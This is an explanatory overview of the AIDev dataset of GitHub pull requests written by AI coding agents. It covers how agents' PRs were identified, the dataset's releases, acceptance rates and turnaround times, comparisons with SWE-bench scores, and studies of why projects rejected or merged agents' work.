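# AIDev: a dataset of GitHub pull requests written by AI coding agents

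## What is in AIDev, and how were the agents' pull requests found?

AIDev is a public dataset of code changes that AI coding agents proposed to software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store, discuss and share code. An AI coding agent is a program built on a large language model that takes a task in ordinary language, reads and edits the project's files, runs tests and returns the finished change. Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed E. Hassan of Queen's University in Canada released AIDev in July 2025 with a paper, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). They wanted a record of what happens when an agent's code reaches a working project, because most evidence about agents until then came from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming problems. The data end in October 2025, so the figures describe the agents of that year.

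### One pull request, step by step

Each project on GitHub has a repository, which holds its files and the history of every change to them. A commit is one saved step in that history, with an author's name and a short message. Programmers usually prepare their commits on a branch, a parallel version of the project, and then open a pull request (PR), a proposal to add those commits to the main version. The project's maintainers can merge the PR, close it without merging, or leave it open. GitHub users can also star a project, which bookmarks it publicly, and AIDev uses the number of stars as a measure of popularity.

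Li, Zhang and Hassan's second paper on the dataset, *AIDev* (2026), illustrates the process with a PR by GitHub Copilot. Someone assigned Copilot an issue, which is a written request for a fix or a new feature. Copilot wrote the code and opened a PR with a detailed description. A human reviewer asked for a correction, and Copilot made it in a further commit and replied to the comment. After an exchange like this, a maintainer decides whether to merge the PR.

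A typical agentic PR (one that AIDev attributes to an agent) has a shorter record than the Copilot example and involves much less conversation. The 2026 version holds detailed records for 33,596 PRs, but its table of links to issues has only 4,923 entries, so at most about 15% of those PRs have a linked issue. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 24.2% of the 33,596 PRs received a formal review and 39.7% drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's.

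### Five agents and five search rules

AIDev began with five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Cognition's Devin, Anysphere's Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how developers use them. Copilot starts from an issue a maintainer assigns to it. Devin takes work through a web page or the chat program Slack, and can also explore a project and pick tasks itself. Developers call Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly from a code editor, a command line or another program.

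These habits affect whose name appears on the PR. Copilot and Devin open PRs from their own GitHub bot accounts, while the other three use the account of the developer who launched them. The author's name is therefore not enough to find all the agents' PRs, so Li and colleagues searched for a different trace for each agent. They adapted most of their searches from PRarena, an existing GitHub project, and wrote the one for Claude Code themselves.

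| Agent | What the search looked for | PRs counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A branch name that starts with "codex/" | 16 May 2025 |
| Copilot | A branch name that starts with "copilot/", plus a check that the account is Copilot's | 1 January 2025 |
| Cursor | A branch name that starts with "cursor/" | 1 January 2025 |
| Devin | Devin's bot account as the author | 24 December 2024 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 24 February 2025 |

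The start dates exclude older PRs that match by accident. The researchers based each date on the product's launch, except for Copilot and Cursor, where they found no official date and used the beginning of 2025.

All five rules depend on a visible trace, and much agent use leaves none. A developer may let Cursor rewrite files in the editor and then open the PR from a branch with an ordinary name, and the search would miss that PR. The search also misses PRs from renamed branches and agents' commits that go straight into a project without a PR. The Copilot rule covers only the version of Copilot that opens its own PRs, not the much older tool that suggests code while a person types. A match also doesn't prove that the agent wrote everything in the PR, since a person can add commits to an agent's branch. Later audits found both human PRs labelled as agents' and agents' PRs that the rules had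 missed.

The rule for Claude Code is the most fragile because it depends on a co-author line. This line names a second author, and Claude Code can add it automatically. If a developer deletes the line or keeps Claude Code from adding it, the PR is left out of the dataset. Li and colleagues describe the line as text in the PR's description, while Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, describe it as text in commit messages. Li and colleagues' account fits the data better. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, found a co-author line in the commits of only 78.4% of Claude Code's PRs in a later version of AIDev, so the rest presumably qualified through their descriptions. If so, the search also misses PRs that have the line in their commits but not in their descriptions.

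### Three releases

Three versions of AIDev matter for the research that uses it. The first release accompanied the 2025 paper. The challenge release was the shared dataset for a research competition at a 2026 conference. Version 4 extends coverage to October 2025 and adds a sixth agent, Google's Jules. Each version has a "popular" subset, which contains much more detailed records of pull requests from projects above a certain number of stars.

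| | First release | Challenge release | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest PRs | 22 June 2025 | 1 August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Agents | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| All agentic PRs | 456,535 | 932,791 | – |
| Projects | 61,453 | 116,211 | – |
| Developers | 47,303 | 72,189 | – |
| Stars needed for the popular subset | at least 500 | more than 100 | more than 100 |
| PRs in the popular subset | 7,122 | 33,596 | 71,677 |
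| Projects in the popular subset | 856 | 2,807 | 6,673 |

The figures for version 4 come from Yu and colleagues, who used only its detailed records. The public copy they downloaded on 30 August 2026 still had no PRs from after October 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) mentions a May 2026 release, which added tables of task labels and human PRs but did not extend the period covered by the five-agent collection.

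The dataset's contents have also changed while its headline numbers stayed the same. On the research archive Zenodo, version 2 of *AIDev* (2025), from August 2025, is 703 megabytes, and version 3 of *AIDev* (2025), from November, is 975. Yu and colleagues found no table of task labels in the copy they downloaded, so they had to work out the labels again from PR titles. Two papers that cite "AIDev" may therefore have used different files.

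### What the records contain

For every agentic PR, AIDev gives the title, description, agent, state and dates, and basic facts about the project and the developer. For the popular subset, the challenge release also includes 39,122 general comments, 28,875 reviews and 19,450 comments on particular lines of code. It lists 88,576 commits and breaks them down into 711,923 records of changes to single files. Researchers can use a further table of 325,500 events to reconstruct when someone opened, labelled, reviewed, closed or merged each PR. The code is incomplete in places because GitHub's data interface may leave out the text of very large changes.

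A GPT model also sorted the PRs in this subset by purpose. The categories come from Conventional Commits, a scheme in which programmers begin a commit message with a word such as "feat" for a new feature or "fix" for a bug fix. According to the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), 43% of the PRs added features, 24% fixed bugs and 12% changed documentation. Copilot was the only agent with more fixes (1,993) than features (1,661), which makes sense for a tool that starts from issues. According to Khosravani and Mockus, the model assigned these labels from PR titles, so a vague or misleading title can put a PR in the wrong group.

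For comparison, Li and colleagues sampled PRs from 2025 in the same popular projects, leaving out those their searches had attributed to agents. They call the rest human PRs. The sample has 6,628 PRs by 2,515 developers in 818 of the 856 projects in the popular subset. Some projects had too few PRs to fill their share of the sample.

Two features of the human sample limit comparisons with the agentic PRs. First, "human" means only that no search rule matched, so the sample can include agent use that the rules missed and the work of ordinary maintenance bots. Second, the sample seems not to have grown with the rest of the data. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which uses an October 2025 update of the challenge release, includes 6,618 human PRs from January to June 2025. Its agentic PRs run to July and come from more than three times as many projects as in the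 first release. The human PRs' commits also had to be fetched from GitHub for that study, because AIDev did not include them.

### What the counts reveal about adoption

Codex wrote most of the PRs in the full dataset. In the first release, it accounted for 411,621 of 456,535 PRs (90%), although OpenAI had launched it only five weeks before the cut-off. These PRs came from 41,619 of the release's 47,303 developers, an average of about ten each, so a few heavy users do not explain Codex's share. Still, the number of PRs is a poor measure of the number of users. Li and colleagues describe one developer who submitted 164 agentic PRs in three days, after submitting 176 PRs without an agent in three years.

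Almost all of this work went to little-known projects. Only 2,686 of Codex's PRs in the first release, fewer than one in 150, were in projects with at least 500 stars. Devin had slightly more PRs in these projects, 2,729, which was about one in nine of its total. Codex's large total is good evidence that many people tried it as soon as it appeared, probably often on their own projects, but weak evidence that established projects had adopted it.

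Each agent's share of the pull requests also depends on the release and star threshold. Codex accounts for 38% of the popular subset in the first release, 65% in the challenge release and 50% in version 4, where Copilot's share reaches 33%. Any average over all the agents' pull requests in AIDev is weighted by these shares, so it depends on the release and threshold too.

Comparing the PRs with other traces of agents' work reveals a larger problem. Khosravani and Mockus searched World of Code, an archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories from GitHub and other hosts. They looked for agents' accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags in authors' names and the configuration files that some agents use. The last column below gives their count of commits up to autumn 2025.

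| Agent | PRs, first release | of these, 500+ stars | PRs, challenge release | of these, 100+ stars | Commits in World of Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 411,621 | 2,686 | 814,522 | 21,799 | 843 |
| Copilot | 16,531 | 1,462 | 50,447 | 4,970 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 1,981 | 144 | 32,941 | 1,541 | 0 |
| Devin | 24,893 | 2,729 | 29,744 | 4,827 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 1,509 | 101 | 5,137 | 459 | 850,157 |

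Codex ranks first by number of PRs but leaves almost no trace in commits, while Claude Code ranks last by PRs and second by commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to how each tool delivers its work. Codex and Cursor run on remote servers and send their code as PRs. Projects often "squash" such a PR, combining its commits into a single new one, which removes the agent's name from the history. Claude Code commits directly and signs its commits.

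One PR can contain many commits, so the columns cannot be compared number for number. Comparing repositories is fairer. Within the period that AIDev's challenge release covers, Khosravani and Mockus found signed Claude Code commits in 7,102 repositories. AIDev has Claude Code PRs from 1,915, and not all of them are among the 7,102. By their calculation, a PR search misses 79% of the repositories that a commit search finds. The commit search missed an even larger share for Codex, finding only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev records it. Khosravani and Mockus treat their own count as a lower bound too, since neither method detects tools that leave no mark.

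The kind of work also differs between the two sources, even for the same tool. New features make up 45% of Devin's classified PRs but 21% of its commits, while fixes make up 27% of the PRs and 46% of the commits. Khosravani and Mockus did not match the two samples by repository, and the commits date from December 2025 to April 2026, months after the last of the PRs, so some of the gap may have other causes. Still, the gap is large enough to make it doubtful that AIDev's task mix represents what agents do in general.

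AIDev also cannot show what share of projects or PRs involve agents, because it does not count all those that don't. Robbes and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), used a different design to estimate the share of projects. They studied more than 120,000 repositories and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

The selection of agents is also out of date. Version 4 has 487 PRs by Jules in its popular subset and none by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Rahman and colleagues searched GitHub in November 2026 for PRs that these agents' accounts had opened and projects had merged between January and June of that year. They found about 76,000 for Jules and 11,000 for Kiro. Their search covers projects of every size, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but AIDev clearly does not reflect how active both agents were. Searching by account would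 not work for some other tools. In the same count, the share of PRs that came from an agent's own account ranged from 98% for Copilot to zero for Codex.

AIDev's totals are best read as a rough minimum for one visible use of coding agents, writing pull requests in public GitHub projects, up to the summer of 2025. They can't be used to rank the agents by popularity.

### The Mining Challenge

Much of the research on AIDev comes from a contest at the International Conference on Mining Software Repositories. The conference has run the contest yearly since 2006, with every team studying the same dataset, and chose AIDev for its April 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro (MSR, 2026). Teams had until 23 December 2025 to submit an anonymous paper of four pages plus references. They could add other public data, but had to document its source, state which version of AIDev they had used and include a section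 on ethics.

The organisers suggested five groups of questions: who adopts agents and how they use them, what agents' code changes look like, how agents handle tests, how reviewers respond, and how agents' work fails or creates risks. The programme lists 62 accepted papers. The best paper award was open only to teams that had published their code and data, and the audience voted on the award for best student presentation.

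Under the conference's rules, the creators of the chosen dataset co-chair the challenge and manage the reviewing. Hassan and Li chaired the session at which the teams presented their work. The challenge gave AIDev dozens of independent users within a few months, and some of them later checked its labels. But all 62 papers use data collected with the same five search rules, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among studies that collected their data separately.

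## How often were the agents' pull requests accepted, and how quickly?

In the first release of AIDev, projects merged human PRs more often than any agent's PRs. The comparison covers 7,122 agentic PRs and about 6,600 human PRs in projects with at least 500 stars, up to June 2025. Li and colleagues report the share of PRs merged and the share rejected, meaning closed without merging. The last two columns are calculated from these shares, counting the remaining PRs as open and the merged and rejected PRs together as "resolved".

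| | Merged | Rejected | Still open | Merged, as a share of resolved PRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 82.7% |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75.4% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 61.6% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 70.5% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50.3% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54.3% |

The running text of the same paper gives slightly different rates for three agents (64% for Codex, 49% for Devin and 35% for Copilot). The differences are about three points at most and don't change the order. Chance is a larger source of error for the agents with the fewest PRs. Claude Code had only 101, so its rate has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and its narrow lead over Cursor and Devin may be due to chance.

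### Open pull requests

Copilot's merge rate is nearly 11 percentage points below Devin's if open PRs count as not merged, but four points above it among resolved PRs. The order reverses because nearly 30% of Copilot's PRs were still open, compared with under 3% of Devin's. Copilot's final rate could be anywhere from 38%, if projects merged none of its open PRs, to 68%, if they merged all of them. Devin's could be anywhere from 49% to 52%. It is therefore impossible to tell from the first release which of the two did better.

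Leaving out open PRs can also lower Devin's acceptance rate relative to Copilot's. Devin can close its own PRs after a week without activity, so a PR that everyone ignores may count as a rejection. An ignored Copilot PR is more likely to stay open and be left out of the calculation.

In the challenge release, the ranking of Copilot and Devin still depends on whether unresolved pull requests are counted. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, counted outcomes for bug fixes only. Projects had merged 42.4% of Copilot's fixes overall and 42.9% of Devin's, but among resolved fixes the rates were 54% for Copilot and 44% for Devin.

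Some PRs were open only because they were new. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, the last merge or closure in the challenge release's detailed records came less than four hours after the last PR was opened. The study also collected its own sample of human PRs from the same months and checked them again in June 2026. Of the PRs resolved by then, about 8% had still been open at the 2025 cut-off.

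### Later releases and the human baseline

The table below shows the percentage of PRs in each release that were merged, counting open PRs as not merged. The figures for the challenge release come from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), and the figures for version 4 come from Yu and colleagues.

| | First release (to June 2025, 500+ stars) | Challenge release (to 1 August 2025, 100+ stars) | Version 4 (to October 2025, 100+ stars) |
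|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65.3% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 59.0% | 65.4% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 65.2% | 52.4% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 53.8% | 55.1% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 43.0% | 50.8% |
| Jules | – | – | 58.1% |
| All agents | 53% | 71.5% | 67.6% |

Most of the rise in the merge rate between the first two releases probably comes from the lower star threshold rather than from rapid progress. Among resolved PRs, the rate was 61% in the first release, which had a threshold of 500 stars, and 77% in the challenge release, which had a threshold of 100. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) applied the 500-star threshold to a later, larger copy of AIDev and also found a rate of 61% (6,774 of 11,048 resolved PRs). Less popular projects merged a larger share of the agents' PRs, and Codex, the agent with the highest merge rate, wrote a larger share of the PRs there.

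The star threshold also matters for the comparison with humans. In the first release, where both groups' PRs came from projects with at least 500 stars, the human acceptance rate was 11.5 points higher than Codex's on all PRs and 7 points higher on resolved ones. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) left open PRs out of the challenge release and reported acceptance rates of 85.8% for Codex and 82.6% for humans. But the human PRs in that release still came from the first release's projects, while many of Codex's came from less popular ones.

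Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) faced a similar problem in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*. They took AIDev's Python projects with more than 100 stars and collected closed PRs themselves, up to 20 November 2025. Projects had merged 90% of Codex's PRs and about 85% of the human ones. The researchers then fitted a model that gives each project its own baseline chance of merging an agentic PR, and estimated each agent's merge rate in a project with an average baseline. Codex's rate fell to 73.5%, while Claude Code's rose from 76% to 84.3%, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The estimates were 63.9% for Cursor, 59.6% for Copilot and 43.0% for Devin. The model covered only agentic PRs, so there is no adjusted human rate for comparison, but Codex's fall suggests that its 90% rate was due in large part to projects that merged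 almost everything.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which used data collected outside AIDev, also found a lower acceptance rate for agents' PRs. It compared 567 resolved Claude Code PRs with 567 resolved human PRs and found that projects had merged 83.8% of the Claude Code PRs and 91.0% of the human ones.

### Results by task

Documentation was the only kind of work in which some agents had a higher acceptance rate than humans. In the first release, projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation PRs and 85.7% of Claude Code's, compared with 76.5% of those by humans. Claude Code's figure represents only about 12 of 14 PRs, so it is much weaker evidence than Codex's, which is based on more than 500. Li and colleagues found that every agent had a lower acceptance rate than humans for new features, bug fixes and performance improvements.

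Documentation raises Codex's overall acceptance rate because Codex's documentation PRs are accepted more often than its other PRs. They made up 21% of its PRs in the first release, compared with 8% of human PRs. Without documentation, Codex's rate drops to about 59% while the human rate stays at 77%, so the gap widens from 11.5 points to about 18.

The challenge release has enough PRs to compare the agents on the commonest tasks. These are Ehsani and colleagues' rates, again with open PRs counted as not merged:

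| | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Claude Code | 75% | 57% | 57% |
| Cursor | 74% | 60% | 68% |
| Devin | 71% | 54% | 43% |
| Copilot | 61% | 38% | 42% |

Every agent had its highest acceptance rate on documentation, but rates varied at least as much between agents as between tasks. Copilot's rate for documentation was well below Codex's rate for bug fixes.

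Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested such differences formally in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*. They kept 7,156 resolved PRs that came from projects with an MIT or Apache open-source licence and had at least one review or comment from someone other than the PR's creator. They then compared the agents in pairs within each task, skipping any pair in which either agent had fewer than ten PRs, which left 64 comparisons.

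Pinna and colleagues used a chi-square test for most of the 64 comparisons, to check whether two merge rates differed by more than chance would explain. They used Fisher's exact test for the 17 comparisons with very small expected counts. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of the 64 tests would be significant by chance even if all the agents were equally good. To account for this, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and accepted only results with a p-value below about 0.0008.

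Six comparisons passed, five of them for bug fixes. The researchers measured the size of each difference with phi, which is 0 when the agent makes no difference to the outcome and 1 when the agent determines it. By convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

| Task | Higher rate | Lower rate | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | Codex | Devin | 0.39 |
| Bug fixes | Cursor | Devin | 0.28 |
| Bug fixes | Copilot | Devin | 0.20 |
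| Bug fixes | Codex | Copilot | 0.19 |
| Bug fixes | Cursor | Copilot | 0.11 |
| New features | Codex | Devin | 0.11 |

The clearest result is Devin's weakness in bug fixing. Projects merged 45.6% of its fixes, compared with 83.0% of Codex's and 80.4% of Cursor's. The other 58 comparisons could have missed real differences between agents, since many involved few PRs and the corrected significance threshold is strict. Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that the six significant results may look stronger than they are, because the tests treat every PR as independent although many came from the same projects.

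They also conclude that task type is a dominant factor in acceptance, because the rate ranges from 84.0% for routine maintenance to 55.4% for performance improvements. That 29-point range is wide, but the acceptance rates of Codex and Devin differ by 37 points on bug fixes alone.

### One agent, several acceptance rates

Published rates for Copilot run from 38% to 69%, though all the studies start from AIDev.

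| Study | Data | Projects | Other filters | Open PRs | Copilot's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | First release | 500+ stars | None | Not merged | 38.2% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | Challenge release | 100+ stars | None | Not merged | 43.0% |
| *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* | Challenge release | 100+ stars | Two rare task types left out; average of ten task rates | Not merged | 45% |
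| Yu and colleagues | Version 4 | 100+ stars | None | Not merged | 50.8% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | Challenge release | 100+ stars | None | Left out | 55.0% |
| Pinna and colleagues | Challenge release | 100+ stars | MIT or Apache licence; outside review or comment | Left out | 68.0% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Own collection, to November 2025 | AIDev's Python projects, 100+ stars | None | Left out | 69.4% |

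The 45% is an average of averages, which gives Copilot's 15 code-style PRs the same weight as its 1,993 bug fixes. The share of PRs that projects actually merged is 43.0%. Ehsani and colleagues counted the same data and got the same figure.

The three other results from the challenge release show how much the acceptance rate depends on which PRs are counted. Leaving out open PRs raises Copilot's rate from 43.0% to 55.0%. Requiring an outside comment and one of the two licences raises it further, to 68.0%. The same two requirements lower Codex's rate from 85.8% to 77.9%, probably because they remove many PRs that projects merged without discussion. The filters therefore shrink Codex's lead over Copilot from 40 points to 10.

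Acceptance rates also depend on the period measured. In Pinna and colleagues' selection, Devin's rate rose by an average of 0.77 points a week over 32 weeks, from around 60% to around 80%, while the other agents' rates stayed fairly level. Over the whole period, Devin's rate is 61.6%, lower than Copilot's 68.0%. In the 11 weeks from 19 May to 30 July 2025, when all five agents were active, both rates are 68.0%.

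### Turnaround time

Projects accepted Codex's PRs much faster than human ones. The table gives the median turnaround time in the first release.

| | Accepted PRs | Rejected PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.9 hours | 27.6 hours |
| Codex | 0.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 2.2 hours | 93.9 hours |
| Cursor | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Code | 6.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Copilot | 17.2 hours | 4.6 hours |

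For accepted PRs, Li and colleagues rate the difference in turnaround time between Codex and humans as medium and the one between Copilot and humans as small. Devin's advantage over humans is negligible despite its lower median, and the differences for Cursor and Claude Code are not statistically significant. All these times exclude PRs that were still open. Copilot had the most of those, so its true median is probably longer than 17.2 hours.

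The challenge release has the same pattern. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, combined merged and rejected PRs and found a median time to a decision of under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot. Codex's mean was about 19 hours, so a minority of its PRs took far longer. Agents' PRs were also merged quickly when they were meant to improve a program's performance. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports a median time to merge of 0.03 hours (about two minutes) for agents and 2.65 hours for humans, although projects merged a smaller share of the agents' PRs (57% against 65%).

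The median merge time combines two quite different groups of accepted PRs. In the challenge release, projects merged 57.7% of accepted agentic PRs within six minutes, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*. The accepted PRs that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Many of the fastest merges probably came from developers approving work they had requested themselves. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the account that opened the PR also merged it in 77.5% of accepted agentic PRs and 57.6% of accepted human ones.

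Turnaround also depends heavily on the project. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* estimates that differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in agentic PRs' turnaround, after allowing for the agent, the size and type of the change, and basic facts about the project. In 280 projects that had both kinds of PR, these differences were larger for agentic PRs than for human ones. In a project one standard deviation slower than average, the typical wait was about 2.8 times as long as in an average project for agentic PRs, and 2.2 times as long for human PRs.

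### Copilot's working time

To measure how fast an agent writes code, which turnaround doesn't measure, Li and colleagues timed Copilot from when it opened a PR to when it finished the job. They could do this because Copilot opens the PR before the work is done. The median was 12.8 minutes. Copilot finished three-quarters of its jobs within 18.5 minutes, but the slowest 5% took more than an hour.

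An accepted Copilot PR therefore spent most of its 17.2 hours waiting for people or going through further revisions. The human and Codex figures are harder to interpret, because a person normally writes the code before opening a PR, and Codex probably does too. If so, Codex's 0.3 hours would be almost entirely the time the project took to decide.

Li and colleagues compare Copilot's working time with records from the Apache open-source projects, where people took over half a day to resolve more than half of even the minor issues. Those issues came from other projects and were not matched to Copilot's tasks by difficulty, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much faster Copilot was.

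## Can acceptance rates be read as a measure of the agents' ability?

Li and colleagues took the agents' low acceptance rates as evidence about benchmarks as well as agents. In mid-2025, the best AI systems solved over 70% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, then a standard test of coding ability, but every agent in the first release of AIDev had a lower acceptance rate than humans. They concluded that models often write valid code that lacks other qualities maintainers want, such as a style and design that fit the project. They expected the gap to shrink, since many of the agents had been public for only about two months.

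This argument claims that benchmark scores overstate how useful agents are and that acceptance rates reflect their ability more accurately. The first claim has held up better than the second.

### Benchmark scores and maintainers' decisions

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is an issue that the project has already resolved. A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The change solves the problem if it passes hidden tests that came with the human fix and older tests that check that nothing else broke.

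SWE-bench Verified is now of little use for comparing the best models. The top score had reached 80.9% by February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting results on it. Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests made scores too low by rejecting correct solutions that lacked a detail missing from the issue, such as a function name. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, tests taken from PRs can be this strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could also reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so they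 had seen some of the answers in training, which makes their scores too high.

Comparing benchmark scores directly with acceptance rates would prove little even if the benchmark were perfect. The 70% came from the best systems on the benchmark, which were not necessarily the products in AIDev. The acceptance rate for human PRs is also a more sensible baseline than 100%, since projects merged only 76.8% of them. Codex's 65.3% is 85% of the human rate.

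METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a more direct test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, so METR expressed the models' results as a percentage of that rate.

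On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the benchmark score. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others did not fix the issue or broke other code.

This is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how often a model's code is ready to merge, because the test results and the maintainers' decisions cover the same patches. It doesn't establish a limit on the models' ability, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

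The maintainers also turned down nearly a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted. They didn't have the projects' usual automated checks, but a difference that large suggests that a single merge decision, such as those recorded in AIDev, is a noisy measure of code quality.

### Why projects rejected agents' pull requests

If acceptance rates measured ability, most rejections would be due to faulty code. Three studies examined samples of rejected agentic PRs by hand. The table combines their categories of rejection reasons into three groups. "Faulty code" includes bugs, failed tests, incomplete work and poor design.

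| Study | Rejected agentic PRs | Faulty code | Other reasons | No reason found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 2% | 27% | 70% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 24% | 36% | 41% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 353 | 36% | 31% | 33% |

The estimates for faulty code differ so much mainly because the researchers accepted different kinds of evidence. Nakashima and colleagues relied on what people wrote in the PR discussions. They read 654 rejected PRs, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from humans, and found no stated reason for 67.9%. The other two studies also counted failed automated checks. If a PR failed its tests and someone closed it without comment, Nakashima's team would have recorded no reason, while the others could have recorded faulty code.

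Failed checks are relevant evidence, although they don't prove why someone closed a PR. Across the 33,596 agentic PRs in the challenge release's popular subset, Ehsani and colleagues found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

Many of the other rejections are poor evidence about the code. In the sample that Ehsani and colleagues read, 228 PRs had no meaningful human response, another 142 duplicated work in other PRs, and 24 proposed unwanted features. Nakashima and colleagues attributed 32.1% of Devin's rejections to inactivity, which is consistent with Devin's tendency to close neglected PRs. They also found PRs that developers had opened only to try out an agent and never intended to merge.

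*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* goes too far in concluding that agents' failures were not the main cause of rejection. It bases this on finding a clear fault in only 126 of the 353 rejected PRs, but another 117 were rejected for unknown reasons. The 126 faulty PRs are a majority (53%) of the 236 with a known reason. Their share of all rejected PRs could be from 36% to 69%, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections involved bad code.

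The share of rejected PRs with clear faults also varied by agent: 24% for Devin, 33% for Copilot, 48% for Codex and 68% for Cursor, although the sample included only 22 of Cursor's. Claude Code had only eight rejected PRs in the sample, too few for a useful rate. Two agents with the same rejection rate could therefore have produced quite different amounts of faulty code.

Human PRs have many of the same problems. Nakashima and colleagues found no stated reason for 62.4% of human rejections, compared with 69.0% of agentic ones. Projects chose another solution in 15.6% of the human cases and 9.2% of the agentic ones. Seven reasons, including excessive size and distrust of AI-generated code, appeared only among agentic PRs. But each accounted for at most 1.5% of the agentic sample, and the human sample was a fifth as large, so their absence from it may be due to chance.

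### What a merge shows

A merge is weak evidence of quality if nobody examined the code. In the first release, Li and colleagues found no explicit review for 58.2% of agentic PRs and 75.3% of human PRs. A maintainer can read a change and approve it without leaving a comment, so PRs with no explicit review may still have been read. But the figures do count against the idea that projects gave agents' PRs less visible scrutiny than people's.

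*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the challenge release and found no recorded review for 61.4% of agentic PRs and visible human participation in only 15.9%. For a fairer comparison, the paper then looked at projects with both agentic and human PRs. In those projects, people took part in the discussion of 30.1% of the agentic PRs and 30.8% of the human ones.

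People's role in those discussions differed between agentic and human PRs. Among PRs with any recorded review, 25.2% of the human ones had only human reviewers, compared with 8.1% of the agentic ones. About 26% of people's comments on agentic PRs were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, versus under 2% on human PRs. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of human oversight.

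These results probably understate both kinds of reviewing. Duma and colleagues counted 39,122 comments on agentic PRs, exactly the number in AIDev's table of general comments. If they used only that table, they left out formal reviews and comments on specific lines of code.

Some projects skip review as a matter of policy. In *LGTM! Characteristics of Auto-Merged LLM-based Agentic PRs*, Branco, Canelas and colleagues (2026) studied "auto-merged" PRs, which projects merge without review. ("LGTM" means "looks good to me".) Projects tended to auto-merge all of their agentic PRs or none, and more mature projects more often auto-merged none. Agentic PRs were auto-merged more often than human ones, with the highest rates for Codex and Claude Code. Auto-merged PRs were also smaller and more focused, so maintainers may have had good reason to trust them. But if a project auto-merges everything, its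 acceptance rate reflects that policy and would be high for almost any agent.

Other merges involved human help. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* also examined 364 merged PRs. In 7.7% of them, the agent revised its work after reviewer feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer added commits before the merge. The researchers found no such involvement in 79.1% and could not tell in the rest. Reviewers had given feedback on or changed 29 of Copilot's 49 merged PRs, but only 1 of Codex's 167. Copilot's merged PRs had therefore often passed a demanding review in which a person supplied part of the solution. Most of Codex's were merged unchanged, either because the code was good or because nobody asked for improvements.

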